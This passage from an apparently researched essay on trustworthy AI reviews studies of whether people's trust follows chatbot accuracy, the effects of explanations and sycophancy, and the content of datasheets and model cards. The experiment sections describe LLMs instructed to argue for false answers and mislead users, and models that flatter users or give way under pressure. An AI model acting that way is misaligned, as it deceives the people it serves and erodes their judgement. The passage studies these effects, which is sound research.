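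Another objection, about legitimacy, is that parliaments should perhaps decide what counts as good enough, because they have democratic authority and can force companies to comply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that law should set the minimum, but see certification as a supplement that can start work while legislators catch up. They point to Connecticut, where the governor signed a law in June 2026 creating a pilot programme for independent bodies that verify AI systems. The state defines the objectives there, so private bodies check systems against goals that elected officials are responsible for. A purely private scheme would have a weaker claim to decide how many needless reviews a city may impose.

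Finally, buyers may not care about certification, because many choose on price, speed or convenience. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that a certificate would then be interesting but commercially weak. They would write it into procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' checks. Suppliers would then have a reason to get certified even if claimants' views didn't change, so high demand for certificates would be poor evidence of public trust.

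### Well-placed trust

Governments often hope that frameworks will raise trust. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found that most AI guidelines treat trust as a precondition for other goals, such as realising AI's full potential for society. Under such guidelines, any increase in trust looks like success.

O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the goal should be for people to trust only the trustworthy, rather than to trust more: "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much.

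This changes the test the third premise must pass. Suppose two cities adopt ethical AI frameworks, one carefully and one only on paper, and trust rises by ten points in both. By O'Neill's standard, this is at best half a success, because people in the second city now have more misplaced trust than before. The useful finding would be that trust rose in the first city and fell or stayed flat in the second.

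O'Neill applies the same standard to auditing in the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Auditing helps when it shows who is trustworthy and who is not, which gives people reasons to grant or refuse trust, but it does not automatically lead to trust. O'Neill adds that much recent auditing has generated mistrust. The audits may have uncovered real failings, in which case the mistrust was deserved, or constant checking may have made honest people look suspect.

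AI research often blurs the distinction that O'Neill's standard depends on. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and found that the papers emphasized technical attributes such as robustness much more than a system's social setting. They also note that scholars use "trustworthiness" both for a quality of a system and for people's impression of the system. A study that measures only the impression can't show whether people's trust is well placed.

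### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI at all. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces Metzinger's reasons to an older debate about trust between people. Metzinger also objected on political grounds, calling the phrase "a marketing narrative invented by industry". He warned that robust AI could let an untrustworthy company or government behave badly more effectively.

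The older debate depends on the difference between trust and mere reliance. People rely on chairs and the weather, which cannot betray them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If a colleague often brings lunch and you come to count on it, you rely on them, but they owe you nothing. Once the two of you have talked about tomorrow's lunch and your colleague has in effect committed to bringing it, you may feel betrayed if they don't.

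On many accounts, trust requires something that only people have, such as goodwill or the capacity to make a commitment. Software has neither, so on these accounts the terms "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" do not apply to it. One can avoid this conclusion by defining trust as a calculation that the other party will do what is expected. But Mark Ryan, whose argument Freiman summarises, replies that this is reliance rather than trust, and recommends the term "reliable AI".

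On this view, trust applies only to the people and institutions behind the system. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts the people who built and maintain it. Joanna Bryson, another of the critics Freiman discusses, adds that complex software is no excuse for losing track of who is responsible, since institutions are complex too and still keep records of who did what. In the philosophy section of *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues similarly argue that engineers should make AI reliable, and that the people who design and deploy it should answer for failures, biases and harms.

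Freiman reports that Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who defend the term, find the traditional account too narrow because people speak of trusting a prosthesis, a guide dog or an institution. These examples show that people use the word broadly, but they don't settle much, since a critic can answer that people use it loosely.

A better defence of calling AI "trustworthy" starts from what the word adds to "reliable", which normally means that a system performs its task well. Software that detects skin cancer can perform well on average and still do badly on dark skin, and nobody may be able to explain its results. "Trustworthy" also covers these further matters, including fairness, transparency and human oversight. Trust in AI would then differ from trust in people, but in both cases a vulnerable person needs reliability and some ethical assurance beyond it. Software could be trustworthy in this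 sense without having motives or making promises.

Using "trustworthy" this way gives a familiar word a second meaning, and readers may still assume the first. Someone who hears that a system is trustworthy may picture a conscientious clerk. One could instead stretch "reliable" to include fairness, but engineers might then treat fairness as a purely technical property to be settled at the design stage.

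Purves and colleagues seek a middle way by treating an AI system as part of an institution. Their account covers only systems that inform decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a burden, which would include the city's software. They consider such a system trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responsive to the morally important facts, and backed by public evidence of both. A claimant's recent hospital stay might be one of those facts. Because the definition requires public evidence, a system that scored claims fairly but in secret would not yet qualify, so documentation has value beyond helping to find faults.

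### What depends on the answer

Part of the dispute is about wording, which can make little difference to legal duties. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues observe that "trustworthiness" appears explicitly in only two articles of the EU's AI Act, one stating the Act's purpose and one on voluntary codes of conduct. A supplier would have the same duties to test and document its system even if Metzinger were right.

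Whether software itself can be called trustworthy matters most when assigning responsibility. Freiman warns that people who treat AI as a moral agent may blame the wrong party, and that those who design, deploy and maintain it may escape scrutiny. Suppose the city's software is accurate overall but biased against single parents. Those who accept the broad notion of trustworthy AI would say that the software is reliable but not trustworthy. Those who reserve trust for people would say that the city is untrustworthy if it knows about the bias and keeps using the software. Both would want the practice to stop, but the first description draws attention to repairing the software, and the second to finding the official who approved it.

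Whether a system can deserve trust also affects what an outside body should certify. If it can, a certificate for the software makes sense, provided it covers fairness and oversight as well as accuracy. If only people and institutions can, the certifier should look mainly at the city and ask whether a named official answers for errors and whether appeals succeed when they should. The certifier would still need the software's test results, since an institution that knowingly relies on a bad tool does not deserve trust.

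Researchers who ask the public "Do you trust AI?" face the same choice. If people can place trust only in other people and institutions, a claimant who answers "no" is judging one of them, and making the software more accurate might not change that answer. Freiman expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to stay in use despite criticism, because policymakers and companies already use it widely. Freiman would rather philosophers study why particular groups distrust the institutions behind AI than correct how people use the phrase.

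## Experiments on whether trust follows accuracy

Good process can earn well-placed trust only if people's trust responds to how a system performs. Researchers can test this by setting how often an assistant is right and counting how often people follow it. Most of the recent experiments use chatbots built on large language models (LLMs). In these experiments, people relied more on more accurate chatbots when they learned the right answer soon after getting the advice, but accuracy barely affected their reliance without that feedback.

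### Three ways to measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask participants to rate, often from 1 to 7, how reliable or trustworthy an assistant seems. Researchers can also measure reliance by counting how often people adopt the advice, especially when it contradicts their earlier view. Neither method shows whether the trust was well placed. Investigators in the city that scores benefit claims could rate the software 6 out of 7 and follow nearly all its scores, and the city still wouldn't know whether they notice the wrong scores. To find that out, researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

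Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use a measure they call false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Suppose an assistant gives four right answers and four wrong ones, and a user accepts three of the right answers and two of the wrong ones. Two of the five accepted answers are wrong, so the user's false trust is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The user also rejects the other two wrong answers, so five of the eight judgements are correct.

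A more cautious user might accept only one answer, which happens to be right. That user's false trust is 0%, but they again make five correct judgements, because they reject three right answers. False trust also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Someone who accepts everything has false trust of 50% here, but would have only 5% with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, without being any more attentive. False trust is therefore useful only alongside the share of correct judgements, and most useful for comparing groups that see the same mix.

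### Aversion and appreciation

Studies from before the spread of chatbots found that people sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes prefer them. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms perform well, and called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. These findings can both be true, since people may favour an algorithm until they see it fail.

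The advice in such experiments was typically a number, a choice between options or a fixed text. A chatbot can also give reasons for its answer and reply to objections. Conversation might help people find out how competent the assistant is, or the assistant might persuade them to make a mistake.

### Assistants with good and bad records

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether trust follows accuracy. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and stated how confident they were. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, although day 5 may seem right at first. The questions were hard, and participants in the first two experiments got only 49% right, about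 what they would have got by guessing.

They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser. The adviser was usually an LLM that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Over the first four chats, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its answer.

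| Experiment | Participants | Did they learn the right answers? | Share who followed the adviser on the last question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% if it had always been right, 80% if right half the time, 61% if always wrong |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90%, 88% and 89% |
| 3 | 420 students | About half of them did | With feedback, 67% if it had always been right and 21% if always wrong; without feedback, 38% and 48% |
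| 4 | 386 adults recruited online | Yes | For an AI adviser, 90% if it had always been right and 55% if right half the time; for a human adviser, 51% and 45% |

In the first experiment, the assistant's record made a clear difference, but 61% still followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times in a row. Jones and colleagues had picked a question each person was very unsure about, and they estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The remaining 21 points suggest that a bad record weakened the assistant's influence but did not end it.

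When Jones and colleagues left out the feedback in the second experiment, the record no longer mattered. But the two experiments ran at different times with different students, so in the third they assigned feedback at random. To make the last question harder to get wrong, they had each participant discuss one that they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, while the assistant argued for the wrong answer.

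In conversations, 67% of students with feedback followed an assistant that had been right until then, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Other participants saw only a one-line hint, and far fewer of them followed it. Chance could easily produce the ten-point gap, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad assistants, but students without feedback gave no sign of being able to tell the two assistants apart.

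Everyone who followed the assistant on that last question switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Trust that matched the assistant's record therefore led more people to accept its next mistake.

Even the students without feedback could partly tell the assistant's true answers from its false ones. In the early chats of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and only 48% of its false ones. But they didn't trust it less later because of the false ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

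People were also better at telling corrections from falsehoods when they were confident in their own answers. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a correction than a falsehood, compared with about one point for people who were 50% sure. People often consult an assistant about things they don't know, which is where they are least able to catch its errors. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to mislead, but those who rated themselves as more expert were not.

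Some real users get feedback much more often than others. An investigator in the city usually finds out whether a selected claim was correct, but learns nothing about the claims the software didn't select. A claimant sees one letter and can't tell how many such letters are justified. A traveller whose AI agent books a bad hotel finds out on arrival, but may never learn that a better one was available.

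### Human and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from OpenAI's GPT-5 and others from a fellow participant. Across all the chats, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. A good record also increased agreement more for the AI than for the human. On the last question, participants agreed with the AI 90% of the time if it had given four right answers, and 55% of the time if it had given two right and two wrong. For human advisers the difference was six percentage points, which could be due to chance.

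The human advisers in this comparison were members of the public doing a quiz. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, and on 48% of the questions it was the opposite of what they had first thought. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether people would follow a chatbot over a doctor or a benefits adviser. People may also give less credit to a human who happens to be right but can't explain why.

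In the first chat, before the AI had a track record, 83% of participants who disagreed with it switched to its answer. After the AI gave four right answers in a row, that share was 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and falls when people see errors. Governments that set out to raise trust in AI often assume that it starts low, although willingness to accept a chatbot's answer in a physics quiz may have little to do with willingness to let software choose whose benefits to review.

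### When ratings and behaviour differ

After the first experiment, students gave the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, although 61% of them had followed it a few minutes earlier. Part of this gap may be because they learned the answer to the last question before they filled in the survey. But survey answers and behaviour also differed in the second experiment, which had no feedback. Students followed all three assistants about equally often on the last question, but in the survey afterwards they estimated that the always-right one had made fewer errors than the others.

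Participants were much worse at judging why an assistant was wrong. They thought the always-wrong assistant was about as likely to have made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9), which was the true explanation. In Lee and See's terms for trust in machines, people learned something about the assistant's performance and almost nothing about its purpose. If a shop provided an AI agent that shops for customers and steers them towards expensive products, they could mistake the steering for honest error.

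### Do explanations help?

Many chatbots now show some account of how they reached an answer. Palod and colleagues tested whether such accounts help people spot wrong answers. They showed high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problems. An AI had answered four of the eight wrongly. Participants judged each answer right or wrong, and earned a fixed fee plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

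There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the model's answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The last two groups saw explanations written after the answer. One group's explanations gave arguments for the answer, and the other's gave arguments on both sides.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
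|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(Palod and colleagues report some of these figures twice, and the two versions differ by up to a point and a half.)

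In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and say only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their tables support only part of this claim. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the group that saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong ones.

But no kind of explanation raised false trust above the level in the answer-only group, which had the highest. Palod and colleagues attribute that group's result to participants' limited knowledge, but knowledge was just as limited in the other four groups. The full trace made people about 15 points more likely to accept a right answer and no more likely to accept a wrong one, as an informative explanation would. It also tied with the two-sided explanation on correct judgements. Among participants who said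 they could not solve a problem at all, false trust was lowest with the full trace (43.9%, against 45.9% with the two-sided explanation).

The choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation depends on whether it is worse to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, readers of the trace would accept 75 right and 54 wrong ones, while readers of the two-sided explanation would accept about 68 and 47, or seven fewer of each. A city worried about needless reviews might prefer the two-sided explanation, if the difference is real.

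Each group made about 200 judgements, so a difference of up to ten percentage points in correct judgements could easily be due to chance. The largest difference in the table is less than seven points. A safer conclusion is that every group did badly. Guessing would have produced 50% correct judgements, and the best groups, which had money at stake, got 60% right.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They called the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the full traces 56.5% of the time, even though another model had written the one-sided arguments afterward. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged 56% of the answers correctly in the first case and 67% in the second.

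### Telling users where an AI is weak

An ethical AI framework might require a supplier to state how accurate its system is. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared a general accuracy statement like this with information about the case at hand. 272 people guessed whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and type of work. Each person made ten practice guesses and then 40 paid ones, and was told the right answer after every guess. The AI that advised most of them was right in 80% of cases.

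Participants without the AI scored 78.0%. Those who saw its suggestions scored 79.0%, and those who also knew that it was right 80% of the time scored 79.6%. Both groups could have done slightly better by copying the AI every time. Two other groups got information about each suggestion, and only they clearly beat the people who worked alone. The group that saw how confident the AI was scored 82.5%, and the group that saw how often it had been right about similar people scored 81.5%.

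Behzad and colleagues had also planned the AI's mistakes. Four of its eight wrong suggestions came with a warning, either low confidence or a poor record on similar people. The other four came with misleadingly good figures. The odds of following a wrong suggestion that carried a warning were about 40% to 45% lower among people who saw this extra information than among those who saw only the suggestion. For the suggestions with misleading figures, the odds nearly tripled among people who saw the confidence figure and nearly doubled among those who saw the record on similar people.

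Telling people about the AI's weaknesses therefore shifted their trust towards areas where it looked strong, whether or not it was. The value of this information depends on how well the supplier knows the weaknesses, which can be hard to find. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model on the AI's mistakes to estimate where it was likely to fail, but the second model's predictions of whether the AI was right were correct only 66% of the time.

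Although the groups had behaved differently, they gave similar answers when asked whether they trusted the AI to give useful suggestions and whether it knew its own limits. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, participants' ratings differed even though their behaviour did not, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

### When AI corrects a human expert

Claimants deal with an official who uses the city's software, rather than using it themselves. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied people in a similar position. Their 157 participants played students who planned a semester's courses with a human adviser. In three of the six versions, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser missed it at first. The adviser then found the problem by checking a rule book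 or asking an AI to check, or the AI flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

Seeing the mistake still lowered participants' trust in the adviser. When no AI was involved, they rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 84.6 out of 100 if nothing went wrong and at 63.9 if the adviser made and then corrected an error. The drop looked smaller when an AI caught the error, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants did not trust the AI more for catching it.

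Participants reasonably thought less of an adviser who had overlooked a rule, so trust did respond to performance here, but only to the performance they could see. An adviser whose mistakes stayed hidden would have kept the higher rating, even with a worse timetable. Organisations that let the public watch their checks therefore risk losing trust when they catch a fault, because the public learns that the fault existed. This fits O'Neill's observation that auditing can generate mistrust.

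The study's design may partly explain why participants didn't give the AI credit. The AI was never wrong when it stepped in, and it gave no indication of its confidence, so participants had little to judge it by. Kim and colleagues also studied only a single session about courses, where a mistake is less serious than in medicine or a benefit claim.

### Flattery and user ratings

Jones and colleagues searched the conversations in their experiments for tactics associated with success, and flattery stood out. When the LLM flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would come round to its answer were about two and a half times as high. They didn't assign flattery at random, so this is a correlation. Other researchers have varied it deliberately, usually calling it sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them more than is warranted.

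*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Endorsement made people less willing to apologise or make amends and surer that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by more in the imagined cases. Participants also rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

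An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports a gain of about 9% in rated quality. Trust in both the AI's competence and its morals rose.

Quarrels between friends have no correct answer to check against, so these experiments show that people trust an AI more when it agrees with them, not that they trust a less accurate one more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also measured accuracy. They gave one model four different sets of instructions and tested its accuracy while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to flatter strongly.

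Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions and another 198 use one to improve their emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also found it less trustworthy than the version without special instructions, which was far less accurate under pressure.

The participants had little chance to see that accuracy. Whether governments should ban single-use plastics is a matter of opinion, and participants mostly saw an assistant that disagreed with them more. Their emails were also no better with the accuracy-first version, so they had no practical reason to overlook its manner. Their ratings fairly reflect how the conversation felt, but they don't measure the assistant's reliability.

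More flattery does not always increase approval. Naveed and Fain found that neither flattering version did better than the version without special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one test. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, but fell when the flattery became obvious, because the AI then seemed biased and less reliable. Cheng and colleagues' chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do. These results would be consistent if people like about as much agreement as they already get and become suspicious only when they notice the flattery.

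In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they seem to have known what they were choosing.

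### Short tasks and long use

Most of these experiments lasted one session, and several took only 15 to 20 minutes. They are good at showing causes. For example, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback in their third experiment, so something about the feedback must explain why the assistant's record mattered in one group and not in the other. The percentages generalize less well, because most products don't deliberately argue for wrong answers and the students had no money at stake.

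Higher stakes might make people more careful, though Palod and colleagues' participants did only a little better than chance even with a small bonus. The experimental setting may also have made people look worse than they are, since Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who looked up an answer, which a careful user at home could do.

Long use could raise or lower people's trust in a chatbot. Someone who asks it for directions every day will see many of its errors and may learn when to doubt it. But if they ask about family quarrels, they may use it for years without finding out whether the advice was good, and may grow attached to it. An experiment with five chats in an hour can't show which effect is stronger.

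*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) covers regular users' discussions of ChatGPT's flattery. Some users say that constant validation has made its feedback worthless to them. Problems of trust came up in only about 1.29% of the discussions, but this low figure is hard to interpret because people who have not noticed the flattery would not post about it.

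### Satisfaction scores as evidence

Satisfaction scores are easy for companies to collect, but the experiments give little support for treating them as proof that a system deserves trust. Participants gave their best ratings to versions of an assistant that gave way under pressure, and to explanations that made them accept more wrong answers. A system can score well at almost any level of accuracy, although a falling score may well be a sign of trouble.

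The scores do more harm if a company uses them to decide how its system should behave. Naveed and Fain cite earlier research in which people comparing answers sometimes favoured the ones that agreed with the user, even when those answers were no more truthful. A developer that trains a model on such preferences, or picks the version with the happiest users, may be selecting for agreement. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers have little reason to correct this, because users keep returning to systems that agree with them.

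Asking people about a specific fault they have had a chance to see is more useful than asking how satisfied they are. When Jones and colleagues asked students who had received feedback how often each assistant had been wrong, the answers closely matched the assistants' actual accuracy. The ratings were 3.0 out of 7 for assistants that were always right, 4.6 for those that were right half the time, and 5.6 for those that were always wrong.

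Survey results also depend on who is asked. The city could survey its investigators and find them delighted with software that saves them time, while the claimants it flags have no say. A better test would measure investigators' decisions on old claims whose outcomes the city already knows. Managers could mix sound and faulty scores in the proportions they expect in practice, then count how many of the scores investigators accept are faulty. If investigators accepted 60 scores and 24 were faulty, the rate of false trust would be 40%.

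## What studies of AI documentation show

Satisfied users are weak evidence that a system deserves trust, so a careful buyer might prefer to read how its makers built and tested it. Ethical AI frameworks call for written disclosures partly for this reason. Researchers have studied what these disclosures contain and, less often, whether they change what people do.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

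A datasheet describes a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet with each component's test results and recommended uses. The datasheet's questions fall into seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. If the data are about people, the creators should report whether those people consented.

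A model card describes a trained model, typically covering its training, evaluation, intended uses and limitations. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and it spread after Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, adopted it.

A system card covers a whole product, including the tools and safeguards around the model. One example is OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses websites on a person's behalf. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested the agent for false statements, unfairness, cyberattack skills and resistance to users who try to get around its rules.

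For the city's claim-scoring software, the supplier might write this model card:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Ranks housing benefit claims so that investigators can choose which to review |
| Uses to avoid | Cutting or stopping a payment without a review |
| Training data | 40,000 claims that another city reviewed between 2021 and 2024 |
| Evaluation | On this city's past claims, 40% of the selected claims contained an error, and the software found 30% of all incorrect claims |
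| Results by group | The software selected single parents with correct claims twice as often as other claimants with correct claims |
| Limitations | Weak on undeclared income; may become less accurate when rents or benefit rules change |

A datasheet for the 40,000 claims would explain how the other city chose them. If its investigators had concentrated on single parents, the software might have learned to do the same. A system card would describe what investigators see on their screens, whether they can set a score aside and how claimants can appeal.

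Such documents could make systems more trustworthy. Developers who write or read them might notice a problem while they can still fix it. The documents might also help buyers choose a better system and give claimants grounds to object.

### Do datasheets help engineers notice problems?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested the first of these ideas on 23 machine learning engineers, who thought aloud while they examined unfamiliar data. They had to plan software for a chain of jewellery shops to detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd gave them 171 photographs, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Face recognition trained on these photographs could work less well for women and people who are not white.

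Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random. Boyd interviewed the engineers after they had worked for about 25 minutes, and left the direct question about ethical or legal problems until last.

| First mention of an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11 engineers) | Without (12 engineers) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
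| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed ethical issues earlier and more often. "Earlier" here means before anyone asked, because Boyd thought the exact times were too unreliable to report. The engineer who never mentioned a problem had not read the datasheet.

The groups were small, and if datasheets made no difference, chance alone would give the datasheet group a lead at least this large about 15% of the time. The recordings make an effect more plausible, since four of the seven engineers raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. One was reading how the photographs had been selected and began to wonder about skin tones.

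Boyd had filled in this datasheet candidly, stating that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their use. A supplier with something to hide might write a vaguer datasheet, which would probably help less. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about racial bias and policing.

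By the end of the interview, 22 of the 23 engineers had named a problem. Simply asking engineers about ethics may therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, with less effort. However, Boyd warns that people who hear the same question at every meeting may start answering no out of habit.

Engineers who noticed a problem did not always know how to solve it. One engineer without a datasheet looked for ways to darken the skin of people in the existing photographs. Four engineers, all with a datasheet, suggested replacing the dataset. But nobody built the software, so Boyd could not measure whether the datasheet would have led to a better system.

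### The people who fill in the form

Boyd's engineers read a datasheet that someone else had written, whereas *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports on people writing the documentation. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company. They do not name the company, although four of the paper's five authors worked at Microsoft. Each practitioner answered Gebru and colleagues' questions about a dataset they had recently worked with.

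The practitioners thought documentation was useful, for example for helping colleagues find data. But they did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though some were about consent, demographic groups and data workers' pay. They thought more about whether they had permission to use the data than about whether they should use it. When they could not answer a question, they usually did not ask anyone for help.

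This result weakens the claim that filling in a datasheet makes people reflect, but it does not contradict Boyd, who studied people reading datasheets. Heger and colleagues caution that they were not evaluating datasheets. They gave participants all the questions at once, in a Word document, about data that already existed. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading the questions before collecting any data, when a team can still change its plans.

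The practitioners wanted software to fill in as much of the form as possible. Gebru and colleagues oppose this because people who leave the form to software don't need to reflect. Some documentation has been automated anyway. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found 639 model cards on Hugging Face with a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools appeared to have generated 542 of those sections. Readers learn something about emissions from them, but the developers may never have thought about the subject.

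### What model cards leave out

Liang and colleagues studied what developers write in model cards. In October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a card, but these accounted for about 90% of downloads. Many of the cards lacked the sections that a cautious buyer would look for first.

| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the 100 cards for the most downloaded models |
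|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

When developers reported test results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set. In the invented card, the city could not use the overall figure of 40% to work out the result for single parents.

Cards have since become more common. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports that 753,881 of the 2.3 million models on Hugging Face in December 2025, about a third, had no card. But a card can contain very little information. The two most frequent words in the cards were "information" and "needed", probably because many developers leave Hugging Face's template blank, with "More Information Needed" under each heading.

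Better model cards also have gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture, computing needs and test measures, but roughly 60% listed uses to avoid, and only about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's results.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 ethical requirements, drawn mainly from 26 guidelines. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, but none explained how the developer protected the privacy of the people in the data. The developers wrote mostly about capabilities and reliability and overlooked explainability, fairness and users' autonomy. Ten cards are too few for precise percentages, but these developers neglected the topics that claimants would care about most.

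Some model cards omit faults that are already public. In 2023 researchers revealed that LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with captions, contained child sexual abuse material. One model trained on LAION data had more than a million downloads in September 2024. The Aspen Institute's *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (2024) points out that this model's card warned that the dataset was "uncurated" but did not mention the abuse material or the study that found it.

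### Do readers act on the cards?

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card changes what users do. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was one of the authors, wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes. The researchers then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group:

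effect = change for models with a new card − change for the control group

For example, if downloads rose by 30% for the first group and 10% for the second, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes changes that affect all the models, such as a busy month on the site. Liang and colleagues report a moderate increase in downloads.

More downloads do not necessarily mean better choices, because a good card should also put off users whom the model doesn't suit. Officials in a city with many single parents might read the invented card and decide not to buy the software, and that decision would count against the card if success were measured by downloads. To test the second way documentation might work, researchers would have to check whether people given a card picked more suitable models than people without one.

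Over the longer run, the link between model cards and downloads looks weak. Bajcsy and Keyrouz measured how many words each card shared with a draft documentation standard and compared this with the model's downloads. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was about 0.3 in two samples of models with widely varying popularity and close to zero among the most popular models. The samples were small, and a card can share many words with a standard without being accurate. Popularity may also lead to better cards, if the developers of popular models have more time to write them.

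### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

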